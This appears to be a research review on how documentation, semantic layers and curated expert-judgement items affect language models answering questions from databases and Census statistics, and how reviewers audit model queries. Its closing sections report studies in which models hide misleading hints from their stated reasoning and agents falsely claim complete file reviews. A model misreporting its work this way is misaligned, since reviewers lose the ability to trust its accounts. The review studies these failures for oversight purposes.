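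The contract contains information that the manual lacks. According to the manual, an empty field means "all values", but some columns in the database express this with an empty list, which the manual never mentions. Ye noticed this in the data and wrote it into the contract. Reversing that reading changes the answers to 87 of 97 questions about payments. The contract also gives its rules as SQL snippets that a model can copy, while the manual gives them in prose. So part of the contract's lead over the manual comes from clearer and more complete documentation, not from the way the model received it. This doesn't affect the comparison with the emptied contract.

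Ye ran each model once. A near-repeat of the GLM run gave a similar total but changed the verdict on 94 of 401 questions. Ye also had to reconstruct the reference answers, and grading against them turned out to be slightly lenient. With the benchmark's own graders, GLM scored 51.9 percent with the contract and 18.8 percent with the pasted manual, so the main contrast still holds.

### Correct rules in a wrong query

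Both the manual and the contract explain that an empty field covers all values, but the models mostly applied this only when they had the contract. One question was about the average fee on a credit transaction of 50 euros. With the contract, the model included the rules whose credit field was empty and got the right answer, 0.352294. With the manual, it left them out and got 0.353053.

The two figures differ by only about 0.2 percent, too little for anyone to spot the error from the size of the number. Asking again under different conditions would not have revealed it either, because the model with no documentation gave exactly the same wrong figure. Agreement between two runs is weak evidence that an answer is correct when both rely on the same misreading.

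Ye then checked the submitted SQL for six fee rules on questions that needed all six. GPT-5.6 included all of them 98 percent of the time with the contract and 4 percent of the time with the manual. The other models did so 39 to 65 percent of the time with the contract and 3 to 9 percent of the time with the manual.

Within each condition, the wrong answers contained the full set of rules about as often as the right ones. Ye deliberately checked only whether a rule appeared, not whether the model had applied it properly. A reviewer who compared the query with the documentation just to see whether the rules were there would therefore learn little about whether the answer is correct. They would have to check how each rule works in the calculation.

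### What a tool does and what it shows

Tools can also provide documentation, even if nobody calls it that. Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, studied an agent that worked through a semantic layer, a list of business terms such as "net revenue" with the tables and columns behind each one. The agent could see the terms but learned the real column names only from a translator, a tool that turned requests in business terms into SQL. Removing the translator would therefore remove both the translation and the agent's only view of the column names.

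To separate them, the team replaced the translator with a simple lookup that returned the table and column behind each term and did nothing else. If *A* is the success rate with the translator, *S* with the lookup and *C* with neither, then

*A* − *C* = (*A* − *S*) + (*S* − *C*)

The total effect is the sum of two contributions, one from the translation itself and one from seeing the column names. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on one group of databases, the total was 6.6 points, too small to be statistically significant. But the two contributions were large and in opposite directions, with −18.3 points from the translation and +24.9 from seeing the names. The translation may have lowered the score because the translator could not express every query.

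The lookup beat the translator in all eight combinations of model and database, six of them by a statistically significant margin. In a further test, the team replaced the column names with meaningless codes. Gemini's accuracy without the translator then fell from 76.8 to 22.2 percent, much as it had in Helwig's experiment with meaningless names. The lookup beat the translator in this test too, so the drop does not show that the translator is indispensable.

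This suggests that an agency could benefit more from a plain list of which column holds which measure than from clever software built on top of it. A reviewer can also read such a list, although the experiment scored only whether the results were right.

### Why a short note beats a long document

Ye's models did better with definitions they could look up one at a time than with a whole manual. Liao and colleagues made a similar comparison on 1,066 questions from a company's finance, treasury, personnel and other departments. Nearly all the questions required knowledge of internal rules, such as how the company defines a measure or which units a report covers.

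The systems answered with no documents, with a long business document, or with short notes containing only the rules relevant to the question. They could always see the database's structure. The best system was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The team also asked human experts to write queries for a sample of 212 questions.

| Execution accuracy (%) | No documents | Long document | Relevant notes |
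|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, all questions | 6.8 | 15.9 | 21.4 |
| Average of the eight systems, all questions | 5.5 | 12.0 | 16.0 |
| Claude Code, sample | 6.1 | 14.6 | 20.3 |
| Human experts, sample | 33.5 | 46.2 | 84.0 |

The long document more than doubled the best score, but the notes did better still with much less text. The documents averaged only a few pages, between 3,600 and 5,300 tokens depending on the department. The national surveys that Li and colleagues used had about fifty times as much text.

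When given a long document, the model has to work out which rules apply to the query and may overlook some of them. Ye cites earlier research in which models retrieved information less reliably from the middle of a long prompt. A lookup avoids both problems by returning one rule just before the model writes the query. The total amount of documentation seems to matter less than how much of it the model has to read at once, since Ye's contract was almost three times as long as the manual it outperformed.

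Results with the notes overstate what documentation can achieve, because the experts who chose the notes also wrote the reference queries and knew which rules mattered. In ordinary use, a person or a system has to find those rules first. An agency can't pick out the right passage for every future question, but it can keep each definition with its variable, as a DDI record does.

The models also had trouble turning a rule into a query once they had found it. Even when given the notes, Claude Code got four out of five questions wrong, and the systems scored close to zero on the finance questions in every condition. Human experts given the same notes got 84 percent right. All eight systems now have successors, which may be better at turning a rule into a query, as GPT-5.6 was in Ye's test.

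Even experts who knew the business got fewer than half the questions right with the long document, and their score rose by 38 points when they had the notes. They were writing queries rather than checking a model's, so this did not test error detection. Still, if experts struggle to find the relevant rule in a few pages, a reviewer checking a model's queries with less knowledge and less time probably will too.

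Liao and colleagues sorted 982 failures by one model, Qwen 3.6 Max. In 54.6 percent, the main mistake was a wrong filter, so the query selected the wrong rows. In another 14.4 percent, the query used the wrong period, unit or level of detail. Wrong filters were also the most common semantic error in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, accounting for 129 of 288. A query with a wrong filter normally runs and returns an ordinary-looking number. The filter is visible in the SQL, but the benchmark did not test whether anyone would notice the error.

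### Marking an error and repairing it

Some documentation contains warnings about faults in the data rather than definitions of terms. Zhang and colleagues had models answer questions about tables with known errors, and the results suggest that such warnings help less than one might hope. These are the scores when the models could run code.

| Correct answers (%) | Original table | Errors marked | Errors repaired |
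|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 46.8 | 56.5 | 98.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.3 | 33.8 | 92.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 47.4 | 58.4 | 97.4 |

The models made few mistakes with the repaired tables, so they could do the calculations. When the tables marked exactly which values were wrong, the models still failed on at least four questions in ten. They had to find any correction elsewhere in the table and apply it in code.

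A typical codebook warning, such as "Some respondents reported monthly instead of annual income", is even less helpful than these markers because it leaves out which respondents are affected and how to handle them. As with a missing-value code, the entry should also give the treatment, such as "where the period column is M, multiply by 12". Zhang and colleagues found some support for this. Qwen's accuracy on a larger set of 313 questions rose by 6.4 points when they gave it the same list of suspected errors with more detailed instructions for handling them. Deleting only the instructions on inconsistent formats lowered its accuracy from 64.9 to 60.7 percent.

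Many errors remained even with the detailed instructions. Among the questions where Qwen's list included every faulty row that mattered, it got 72 right and 39 wrong. An agency that can repair the data should expect a bigger gain from doing so than from any warning. For instance, it could publish an extra column with all incomes converted to annual amounts. Ye's ready-made views likewise helped more than written formulas.

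However, repairs can make a reviewer's job harder. Zhang and colleagues' markers left the faulty value visible in the table, but their repaired tables contained only the corrected values, and the team had dropped some rows entirely. A reviewer who would disagree with a correction would have no way of knowing it had been made. An agency can avoid this by keeping the original column and recording what it changed.

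Models can't yet be trusted to write the warnings either. Human reviewers had found no error that affected the answer in 13 tables. Qwen inspected each of these tables five times, and in 10 of the 13 it flagged at least one row. The sample is small, but a reviewer who received so many false alarms might soon stop reading them.

### Which fields and descriptions help

An agency with limited staff has to decide which parts of the documentation to write first. Wang and colleagues tested several parts by adding or removing one at a time while GPT-4o answered difficult questions from BIRD. Every version of the documentation included column names, data types, descriptions and example values, so the test did not measure how useful those are.

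| Metadata supplied | Execution accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The full selected set | 67.5 |
| Without value patterns and ranges | 62.0 |
| Without notes on similar columns | 66.0 |
| Without table descriptions | 66.5 |
| Without notes on how columns depend on each other | 67.0 |
| With the number of rows added | 66.0 |
| With the number of missing values added | 65.0 |
| With the minimum length of values added | 66.5 |

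Removing patterns and ranges was the only change that made a large difference to accuracy. A pattern shows the format of the values in the database. If the database stores a school's charter number as "0040", a query for "40" finds nothing. The smaller differences could easily be due to chance, and nothing suggests that adding more fields helped.

Including the number of missing values lowered the model's score, if anything, but a reviewer deciding whether to trust an average needs to know if half the answers are missing. An agency that kept only the fields that improved execution accuracy might remove information that people need to judge the result. It could instead store the full record and send the model a shorter version.

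Many organizations have no column descriptions. Cai, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, examined five large company datasets and found that more than 95 percent of the columns had none. Their system uses a language model to write the missing descriptions. It first expands abbreviations consistently across the dataset, so that "wt" does not become "weight" in one column and "witness" in the next. It then drafts a description, writes questions someone might ask about the column, and rewrites the description if a search for those questions finds a different column first.

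The team measured how often a search ranked the right column first. This is a necessary step towards a correct query, but it is not execution accuracy. These are the results for three of the public databases.

| Right column ranked first (%) | ASIS | KIS | NPFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbreviated names, no descriptions | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Descriptions from a single prompt | 13 | 15 | 11 |
| TACO's descriptions | 29 | 53 | 42 |
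| TACO's descriptions, from names written out in full | 71 | 82 | 86 |

TACO's descriptions helped a great deal, and starting from full column names gave a further gain that was about as large or larger. This is partly because a language model wrote the test questions from the full names, so the wording was likely to match. Even so, naming a column "employee_salary" instead of "esal" takes almost no effort when somebody creates the table, and it helps all the people and machines that read the table later.

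Poor descriptions can be worse than none. In a company's finance data, a search using only the names ranked the right column first 52 percent of the time, and adding descriptions generated with a single prompt lowered this to 48 percent. In a technology company's data, adding such descriptions lowered the figure from 40 to 32 percent.

Generated descriptions may also make mistakes less visible. A reviewer who sees a column called "OI" with no description knows that its meaning is uncertain. If the model has added a fluent sentence saying that the column holds the observer's initials, the reviewer can no longer see that uncertainty, even though TACO was given only table and column names, not the values. The team had people check the tenth of the names for which the model's confidence was lowest. This worked about as well as checking a random tenth, so the model's confidence was a poor guide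 to which names people should check.

### Fewer errors or more visible ones

Execution accuracy counts a refusal and a plausible wrong number as the same failure, so it can't show whether documentation has changed the kind of errors that remain. Suppose that without documentation a model fails on 50 questions in 100, and in 15 of those cases it refuses or makes an obvious error. With documentation it fails on 30, but always with a plausible wrong number. Accuracy has risen by 20 points, while the number of errors that are hard to notice has fallen by only 5, from 35 to 30.

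Something like this happened on a small scale in Ye's experiment. Models sometimes used up their allowance before reaching an answer, which an ordinary user would notice. Sonnet did so on 43 questions with no documentation, 32 with the pasted manual, and none with the full contract. Ye's software made the models answer anyway so that it could score them, and GLM's forced answers were almost all wrong. The contract prevented these visible failures along with many hidden ones, but the remaining wrong answers all came from runs that finished normally.

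Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite one report of a change in the other direction, from a test by dbt Labs, another company that makes semantic-layer software. The models' failures were usually confident wrong numbers when they wrote SQL freely, and usually refusals when they worked through the semantic layer. The test had only 11 questions, which each model answered 20 times. With the semantic layer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 98.2 percent, or about four failures in 220 answers, so there were few errors from which to draw a conclusion.

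The explanation is still plausible. In that kind of semantic layer, the model chooses from a list of defined measures, and ordinary software turns the choice into SQL. If the user asks about something that isn't on the list, the software returns an error. A written document with the same definitions can't stop a model from making up its own when none of them fits, so the refusals come from the software that enforces the definitions rather than from the definitions themselves.

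*Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that a semantic layer makes queries easier to interpret. A reviewer can read "net revenue" more easily than a column code. But the software rejects a query only when a measure is undefined, so it would accept gross revenue in place of net, just as the ECB's system accepts a valid key for the wrong series.

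## Adding expert judgement about fitness for use

A model can choose the right series, place and year, copy the figure exactly, and still give an estimate that is too uncertain to rely on. Fitness for use means whether data are good enough and of the right kind for a particular purpose. A definition isn't enough to establish this, because the poverty rate is defined the same way for every county but the quality of the estimate varies from one county to the next.

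### A poverty rate with a 12-point margin

Suppose somebody asks for the poverty rate in a small county, and the American Community Survey estimate is 18 percent, with a margin of error of 12 percentage points. The Census Bureau publishes these margins at the 90 percent confidence level, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 30 percent.

To judge whether that is too uncertain, statisticians first work out the standard error, which measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one sample to another. A 90 percent margin is 1.645 standard errors wide on each side, so

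standard error = 12 / 1.645 = 7.3 points

They then divide the standard error by the estimate to get the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = 7.3 / 18 = 41 percent

A common rule treats an estimate as unreliable for most purposes if its coefficient is above 40 percent, so this one narrowly fails. As a shortcut, the coefficient is above 40 percent whenever the margin of error exceeds about two thirds of the estimate (0.4 × 1.645 = 0.66).

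The rule is only a convention, and it can mislead. Based on the same survey answers, 82 percent of residents are *not* poor, also with a margin of 12 points. The coefficient for that figure is 7.3 / 82, or 9 percent, which looks excellent, although the two figures contain the same information. Whether an estimate is good enough also depends on its use. The poverty estimate can't show whether the county qualifies for a grant reserved for places with poverty above 20 percent, but it is good enough to reject a claim that half the residents are poor.

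A test of execution accuracy would detect no mistake in a model's answer of "18 percent." The data given to the model may even have included the margin of error.

### Short statements from a statistician

*Pragmatics as Point-of-Decision Expert Judgment for Federal Statistical Data* (Webb, 2026) proposes sending the model short statements of expert judgement along with the data. Brock Webb works at the Census Bureau, but the project's public page, *Open Census MCP Server*, describes the project as an independent experiment that the bureau has not endorsed. The name "pragmatics" comes from the philosopher Charles Morris, who in 1938 distinguished between the form of signs (syntax), what they refer to (semantics), and how people interpret and use them (pragmatics). In Webb's scheme, file formats and APIs are the syntax of official statistics, definitions are the semantics, and judgements about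 fitness for use are the pragmatics.

Each statement, or item, has five parts.

| Part | What it holds | In the item on the 40 percent rule |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The judgement, in one to three sentences | Above 40 percent, an estimate is unreliable for most purposes; the formula follows |
| Latitude | How much room experts leave for disagreement | "Narrow", because the rule is widely accepted but not universal |
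| Triggers | Keywords in the language of users | Words that match a request for "small county poverty data" |
| Links | Other items that should arrive with it | How to read a margin of error; what period the estimate covers |
| Provenance | The document, section and page behind it | The Census Bureau publication that supports the rule |

Latitude has four levels: none, narrow, wide and full. "None" is for hard facts, such as that the survey's one-year estimates cover only areas with at least 65,000 people. "Wide" is for real trade-offs, such as whether to use a one-year estimate, which is more recent, or a five-year one, which is more reliable. "Full" is for background information. Of the 36 items in Webb's catalogue, 21 are narrow. The latitude level could be useful in the example above, where the coefficient is just over the threshold. If the model is told that the threshold is a convention,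 that is a reason to give the range with a warning instead of refusing to answer.

Webb describes the catalogue's items as facts, not instructions, but some of them are instructions. One begins "Never directly compare ACS 1-year estimates with 5-year estimates" (ACS is the American Community Survey), and another gives the model a check to carry out whenever someone asks about a small place.

To get the items, the model requests guidance on one or more topics, such as "small_area" or "margin_of_error". The system looks up each topic in a fixed table, follows the links and returns everything it finds. It does no similarity search, so it always returns the same items for the same topics. Webb repeated the lookups for all 39 test questions twice and got identical items each time. However, the model chooses the topics itself, so models that choose different topics will receive different items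 for the same question.

### Thirty-nine questions in three versions

Webb tested the items on 39 questions about Census data. Fifteen were ordinary, such as a request for the median household income in Cook County, Illinois. The other 24 each contained some difficulty, such as a request for the population of "Washington", or for monthly employment data from a survey that does not produce any.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every question three times, always with the same tools for fetching Census data. The first time it had no other support. The second time it used RAG, which gave it the five most similar of 311 passages from three Census Bureau publications totaling 354 pages. The third time it had the 36 curated items, drawn from the same publications.

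Software had turned most of those pages into a network of 5,233 pieces of information and picked out candidates that fitted the federal data quality framework. An expert cut the candidates down to 34 items and wrote two more by hand, with an AI assistant, because neither is explicit in the documents. One of the two is that some American cities belong to no county. Thirty-four of the 36 items came from published handbooks, although Webb argues that such judgement is rarely written down. For this survey, at least, the harder problem seems to be giving the model the right sentence at the right moment.

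Three language models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then compared the answers in pairs without being told which version was which. They gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points on each of five criteria: choice of source, method, treatment of uncertainty, use of definitions, and whether another analyst could trace the numbers. Each model compared each pair six times, three times in each order.

| | No support | RAG | Curated items |
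|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality score, out of 2 | 0.99 | 1.14 | 1.53 |
| Fidelity | 78.3% | 74.6% | 91.2% |
| Claims that contradicted the data | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Average output per question, in tokens | 679 | 714 | 975 |
| Cost per question | $0.03 | $0.08 | $0.11 |

Webb reports the differences in quality as Cohen's *d*, which compares the size of a difference with how much it varies. For paired answers like these,

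*d* = average difference / standard deviation of the differences

Answers scored 0.539 points higher on average with the items than with no support. The differences had a standard deviation of about 0.37, so *d* was 1.44. Compared with RAG, the average gain was 0.385 points and *d* was 0.92. Researchers usually call a *d* above 0.8 large. If the differences were normally distributed, the items would have improved the answers to about 93 percent of questions compared with no support, and about 82 percent compared with RAG.

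A large *d* can also come from a tiny improvement on nearly every question, so the raw difference matters too. Here it was half a point on a two-point scale, which is not tiny. The effect was largest for the treatment of uncertainty, with a *d* of 1.35 against no support and 1.04 against RAG, as one would expect from items about margins of error.

### What the fidelity score counts

According to *CQS Evaluation Pipeline* (2026), a program extracted each factual claim from the answers and compared it with the data the model had fetched. Fidelity is the share of all claims that matched the data or were correct calculations from them. A claim with no identifiable source lowers the score as much as a false one, so RAG did not get a quarter of its numbers wrong, even though its fidelity figures may give that impression.

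For RAG, this works out at roughly 265 matching claims out of 355, with three wrong and 87 without a source. With the curated items, about 322 of 353 claims matched, one was wrong and 30 had no source. The items mainly reduced the number of claims that the program could not trace, which helps anyone checking an answer. They did little to improve the accuracy of the numbers, which was already high.

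Fidelity also does not measure fitness for use. An answer that gave only "18 percent" for the small county would get a perfect fidelity score, and so would a figure copied accurately from the wrong series.

The study has a stricter measure of whether a claim can be traced to a particular data request. *Numbers Registry* (2026), the project's list of results, classes 29.5 percent of claims as fully auditable with the curated items, 21.8 percent with RAG and 6.2 percent with no support. The last two figures are doubtful because the shares of auditable, partly auditable and unauditable claims add up to 116 percent for RAG and 84 percent for no support. Some of these shares are probably in the wrong row. The shares for the curated items add up to 100 percent, but even with those items, more than two thirds of the claims were not fully traceable.

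### Reasons for caution about the quality scores

Webb, the study's only author, built both the items and the test, and the two overlap. One test question asks about Alexandria, Virginia, which is one of the cities outside any county, and another asks for one-year estimates for Sioux County, Nebraska, which is far too small to have them. The items cover both points. The scoring guide, *Consultation Quality Score (CQS) Rubric Specification* (Webb, 2026), rewards margins of error, coefficients of variation and well-explained refusals, and its example of a good refusal uses the same 40 percent cut-off. These are sensible criteria, but a model that has just read the items has seen what the judges reward, so the scores may partly measure how well it repeats the items.

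Webb's main defence against this is that the items helped more on ordinary questions (*d* = 2.35 against no support) than on difficult ones (1.14), although he had expected the reverse. He concludes that he did not simply fit the items to the difficult cases. This is a fair point about the choice of questions, but it does not address the scoring guide. An answer about a large county can gain points for a margin of error and a note on the survey period, even when the estimate is so precise that neither would affect anyone's decision. The small-county problem that motivates the idea is among the difficult questions, where the gain was smaller.

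The instructions also differed. With the items, the model had to consult the guidance before doing anything else, whereas with RAG it could use the passages "where applicable". Webb did not test the simpler alternative of adding one sentence that asks the model to check whether each estimate is reliable. Claude very probably already knew what a coefficient of variation was, so such a reminder might have produced some of the gain.

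The model's answers were also about 37 percent longer with the items than with RAG, and language models used as judges tend to rate longer answers higher. Webb planned a check for this and lists it among the study's limitations, along with the small number of questions and the use of a single model to answer them.

The model received an average of 21.8 of the 36 items for each question, partly because the tool's description recommends asking for more topics when in doubt. This guidance came to about 16,100 characters, almost exactly as much as the five RAG passages. The similar length makes the comparison fairer, but it weakens Webb's explanation that the items worked better because they were selective. They may have worked better because every sentence was about how to use the data. The content of the two versions was also not strictly identical, because one item lists the releases available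 in December 2025 and all three source documents are older than that.

An earlier run suggests that the experiment's design affects the results. *RAG Ablation Findings* (2026) reports that RAG scored higher than the items on choosing the right data (1.80 to 1.58), though the items scored higher overall. Webb later found that only the version with the items could fetch data, and repeated the experiment with equal access. The items then scored higher on choosing data as well.

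### The expert review

People who know the survey could settle much of this by ranking the answers, and *Expert Review Materials* sets out a plan for doing so with 20 of the questions. Experts would see the three answers to each question in random order, without knowing how the model had produced them, and rank them by how much they would trust them for a real decision. Webb would then compare their rankings with those of the AI judges.

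The review does not seem to have taken place. The plan is labelled a "scaffold", and the form and answer key are still on its to-do list. Webb's February 2026 draft states that no human expert evaluated the answers. The abstract of the published version, *Pragmatics* (2026), gives the same results without mentioning experts. The slides for Webb's April talk, *Building with MCP, Agentic Systems, and Open Data* (2026), cite the paper but report no review.

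This gap is serious because America's DataHub calls expert review of questions and answers "essential" in its advice on testing language models with federal data. Using questions with known answers, as Nigenda and colleagues did for the same survey, would also strengthen such a test. This would work for the coefficient of variation, because a program can find the estimates for which it exceeds 40 percent and count how often the model warns about them. It would not work for judgements on which experts differ.

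The study is good evidence that a model given expert guidance includes more of that guidance in its answers. A statistician would likely consider those answers better, but this has not yet been tested.

### When longer descriptions make search worse

Webb attributes RAG's weak performance to similarity search's difficulty in distinguishing similarly worded texts. Census documents are an extreme case. For example, a description of median household income in a county shares most of its words with a description of income per person in a metropolitan area.

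He tested this on 2,500 Census variables. The first version of each description was the variable's label, the second added the concept it belongs to, and the third was a longer description written by a language model. He measured how similar the variables' embeddings were to one another. *Semantic Smearing* gives the average similarities for MiniLM, a small embedding model, on the usual scale with a maximum of 1.

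| Description of each variable | Average similarity between variables |
|---|---|
| Label only | 0.48 |
| Label and concept | 0.43 |
| Longer description written by a model | 0.63 |

The longer descriptions reduced the embedding model's ability to separate variables from different groups by 63.7 percent compared with label and concept. The reduction was 86.5 percent with RoBERTa-large, a bigger model. The extra text was mostly standard phrases about the survey, which made unrelated variables look alike.

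In the first two rows, adding the concept made the variables *less* alike, because it supplied words that differ from one group to another. So extra text isn't harmful in itself. Gao and Metaxas (2026) reach a compatible conclusion in *Semantic Shift*, a more general study of embeddings. They argue that the harm depends on how much the meaning changes within a text, since the embedding model has to represent all of it as a single list of numbers. The meaning would change a lot, for example, in a variable description that moves on to sampling, confidentiality and inflation.

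This does not necessarily contradict Cai and colleagues, whose generated descriptions made the right column much easier to find. Their system revised any description that failed a search test, which favours wording that sets the column apart. Webb did not test his descriptions this way. He measured how similar the variables were to each other, not whether a search found the right one, and the RAG system in his main experiment searched passages from handbooks, not variable descriptions. The link between his two experiments is therefore plausible but indirect.

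To make its variables easy to find, an agency could keep the searchable descriptions short and specific, and store general notes on method in a separate field that the model reads after finding the variable.

### What the items offer a reviewer

Provenance lets reviewers check the guidance quickly. A reviewer who doubts the 40 percent rule, for example, can go straight to its source page instead of searching 354 pages. The fixed lookup helps reviewers reconstruct what the model was given, because a record of the requested topics and the collection version is enough to recover every item. With RAG, somebody has to save the passages, because changing the embedding model or splitting the documents differently can change which ones are retrieved.

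Both features also make maintenance easier. When a handbook changes, an editor can find the items that cite it and see which topics they affect. The item listing the December 2025 releases will need regular updates. *RAG Ablation Findings* estimates that curating the items took a few days, compared with half an hour of computing to prepare the RAG passages.

None of this shows whether the model followed an item, so a reviewer still has to compare the guidance with the answer, and 22 items are a lot to read for one poverty rate. A warning about a large margin of error also alerts the reader to weak data, but not to a mistake by the model. If the model had fetched the figure for the wrong county, the warning could be correct for that county and make the answer look more careful than it was.

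Webb's study had no human readers, so it cannot show whether the items help people reject a bad estimate or notice a misreading.

An agency would not need to rely on the model's judgement for the coefficient of variation. The calculation takes two divisions, so the API could return the result with every estimate. *RAG Ablation Findings* similarly suggests attaching a note to the figure that warns when the coefficient is too high. Its example uses a cut-off of 30 percent instead of 40, which is a good reason to show readers the coefficient as well as the warning.

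## How explicit documentation lets a person check a model's reading

An audit of how a model interpreted the data has five parts:

1. The documentation entry for the data, with its identifier and version
2. The model's stated reading of the question
3. The query or code that the computer ran
4. The result it returned, before the model put it into words
5. The reviewer's comparison of all these with the question

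Software can save everything up to the result, but a person has to make the comparison. The effort this takes depends on how easily that person can read the saved parts side by side.

### "The unemployment rate in March"

Suppose an editor wants to know whether the US job market is improving. They ask a model for the unemployment rate in March 2026 and the change since February, and it replies "4.3 percent, down 0.4 points". The saved record might look like this (the layout is invented, but the figures are real).

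| Part | Saved content |
|---|---|
| Stated reading | "Monthly national unemployment rate, people aged 16 and over" |
| Query | Measure: unemployment rate; area: US; adjustment: U; period: February to March 2026 |
| Documentation | Seasonal adjustment code list, last modified 19 July 2008 |
| Result | 4.7, 4.3 |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Seasonal Adjustment Code* defines U as unadjusted and S as seasonally adjusted, in one sentence. Seasonal adjustment removes changes that recur every year, such as those caused by weather, holidays and school terms. An editor who asks whether the market is improving needs the adjusted series. The editor can see that the model used the unadjusted series by checking one letter against the definition, without repeating the analysis.

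The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes both series in the same table.

| | February 2026 | March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, unadjusted | 4.7% | 4.3% | −0.4 points |
| Unemployment rate, adjusted | 4.4% | 4.3% | −0.1 points |
| People employed, unadjusted | 162,153,000 | 162,764,000 | +611,000 |
| People employed, adjusted | 162,912,000 | 162,848,000 | −64,000 |

The March rate is 4.3 percent in both series, so an editor who compared the model's figure with the official headline would have found that they matched. The misreading shows up only in the monthly change. The bureau puts the margin of error for a monthly change in the rate at about 0.3 percentage points, so using the wrong series makes a change too small to distinguish from zero look like an improvement. The number of people employed rises in one series and falls in the other.

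The stated reading in this record is true but omits the one choice that mattered. Stated readings will often have this weakness, because a model that overlooked the adjustment is unlikely to mention it. The query has to include the choice, because the database requires a code to select a series.

Reading a code also requires the right list. SDMX has had its own list for seasonal adjustment since 2014, which uses the letter N for unadjusted data. The version of the data matters too, because the bureau revises five years of seasonally adjusted data once a year.

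### What a missing part makes uncheckable

| If this is missing | The reviewer cannot check |
|---|---|
| Documentation entry | What U means |
| Its identifier and version | Whether that definition applied to these data |
| Stated reading | Whether the model misunderstood the question, or understood it and wrote a faulty query |
| Query or code | Whether the computer did what the stated reading describes |
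| Result | Whether the answer repeats the figure that the database returned |
| Comparison | Anything, because the U stays in a log that nobody opens |

Losing the query does the most damage. If the model had written "seasonally adjusted rate" and then sent the code U, a reviewer without the query would have had a plausible but false account of the figure. Without the stated reading, the reviewer could still detect the error from the U, but it would be harder to fix, because the editor would not know whether to rephrase the question or report a software fault.

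Code does not record what the analyst was trying to do. Whether a filter such as *age above 15* is right, for example, depends on the purpose of the analysis. *Code availability is not enough* (2026) proposes a structured record of the objective and the decision at each step of an analysis, from which a language model writes the code. When the record is faithful, the remaining errors are mostly programming mistakes, such as a misnamed argument, and running the code exposes many of them. A reviewer can then question the decisions without reading the program line by line.

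### How many misreadings get through

Let *e* be the share of answers that rest on a misreading, and *d* the share of those misreadings that reviewers catch. The share of all answers that are undetected misreadings is then

*u* = *e*(1 − *d*)

The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from any study.

| Situation | *e* | *d* | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.30 | 0.40 | 18% |
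| Half as many misreadings | 0.15 | 0.40 | 9% |
| Same misreadings, better detection | 0.30 | 0.70 | 9% |
| Both improvements | 0.15 | 0.70 | 4.5% |
| Half as many misreadings, no checking | 0.15 | 0 | 15% |

At the starting point, 30 answers in 100 rest on a misreading. Reviewers catch 12 of them and miss 18. Raising *d* from 0.40 to 0.70 helps exactly as much as halving *e*, because it halves the share that reviewers miss, from 0.60 to 0.30.

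The last row describes an office that trusts the improved model so much that it stops checking. Its rate of undetected misreadings still falls slightly, from 18 percent to 15. But in an office that already caught 70 percent of misreadings, the rate would rise from 9 percent to 15. Whether more accurate answers make up for less checking therefore depends on how good the checking was.

The formula ignores false alarms. A reviewer who rejects every answer has a *d* of 1 and is no use to anybody.

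### Why the query is better evidence than the explanation

Most people would rather read a model's plain-language explanation of how it arrived at an answer than the SQL. But the explanation is more text from the same model, and it may have played no part in producing the figure. The query did help produce it, so changing U to S in the query changes the February figure from 4.7 to 4.4. If the software that runs the query also writes the log, the log accurately records what the computer ran, even if the model sent the wrong query.

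Researchers call a model's explanation faithful when it reflects what led to the answer. To test this, they give a model a multiple-choice question with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favors option B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 percent.

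Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test with 12 open-weight models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These rates depend partly on the scoring method, since three automatic classifiers applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Many models write out their thinking before they answer, but users often see only the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the thinking with the answer in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint.

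| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking and answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have found no mention of the hint in about two thirds of these cases. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which did best in *Lie to Me*, mentioned the hint in its thinking but not in its answer in 92.5 percent of its cases. So the answer a model gives its users can leave out useful information that its reasoning contains. These counts are rough, because they come from a keyword search, which misses paraphrases and can pick up ordinary words such as "source" or "pattern".

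However, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason before answering mention such cues significantly more often than models without this training. Reasoning text is therefore worth keeping, even if it is incomplete.

Honest reasoning can also be hard to interpret. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step in a model's reasoning affected its final answer. They restarted the model 50 times from each point in the reasoning and counted how often it reached the same answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. One remark had no effect, and the other raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52 to 94 percent. Language models that read the text could pick out the important steps better than chance, but far less accurately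 than the measurements allowed. The study used small models, mainly on mathematics, and had no human readers.

In these experiments, no one asked a model which column it had used and why. A model has to name a column in its query, so its explanation of that choice may be more reliable than its explanation of what influenced its answer to an exam question. Either way, a reviewer who has the query can compare the explanation with the code.

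### Reports and logs

An agent that works for an hour produces more than one query. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) distinguishes the plan and the report, which the agent writes, from the log, which lists the tools it actually called. Two studies from autumn 2026 measured how far reports can replace logs.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as a software repository or a collection of proofs, and to report how they had scoped the review. In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file, even though reading a single distinctive line counted as opening it. In 80.4 percent of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed deliberately planted defects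 about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened everything.

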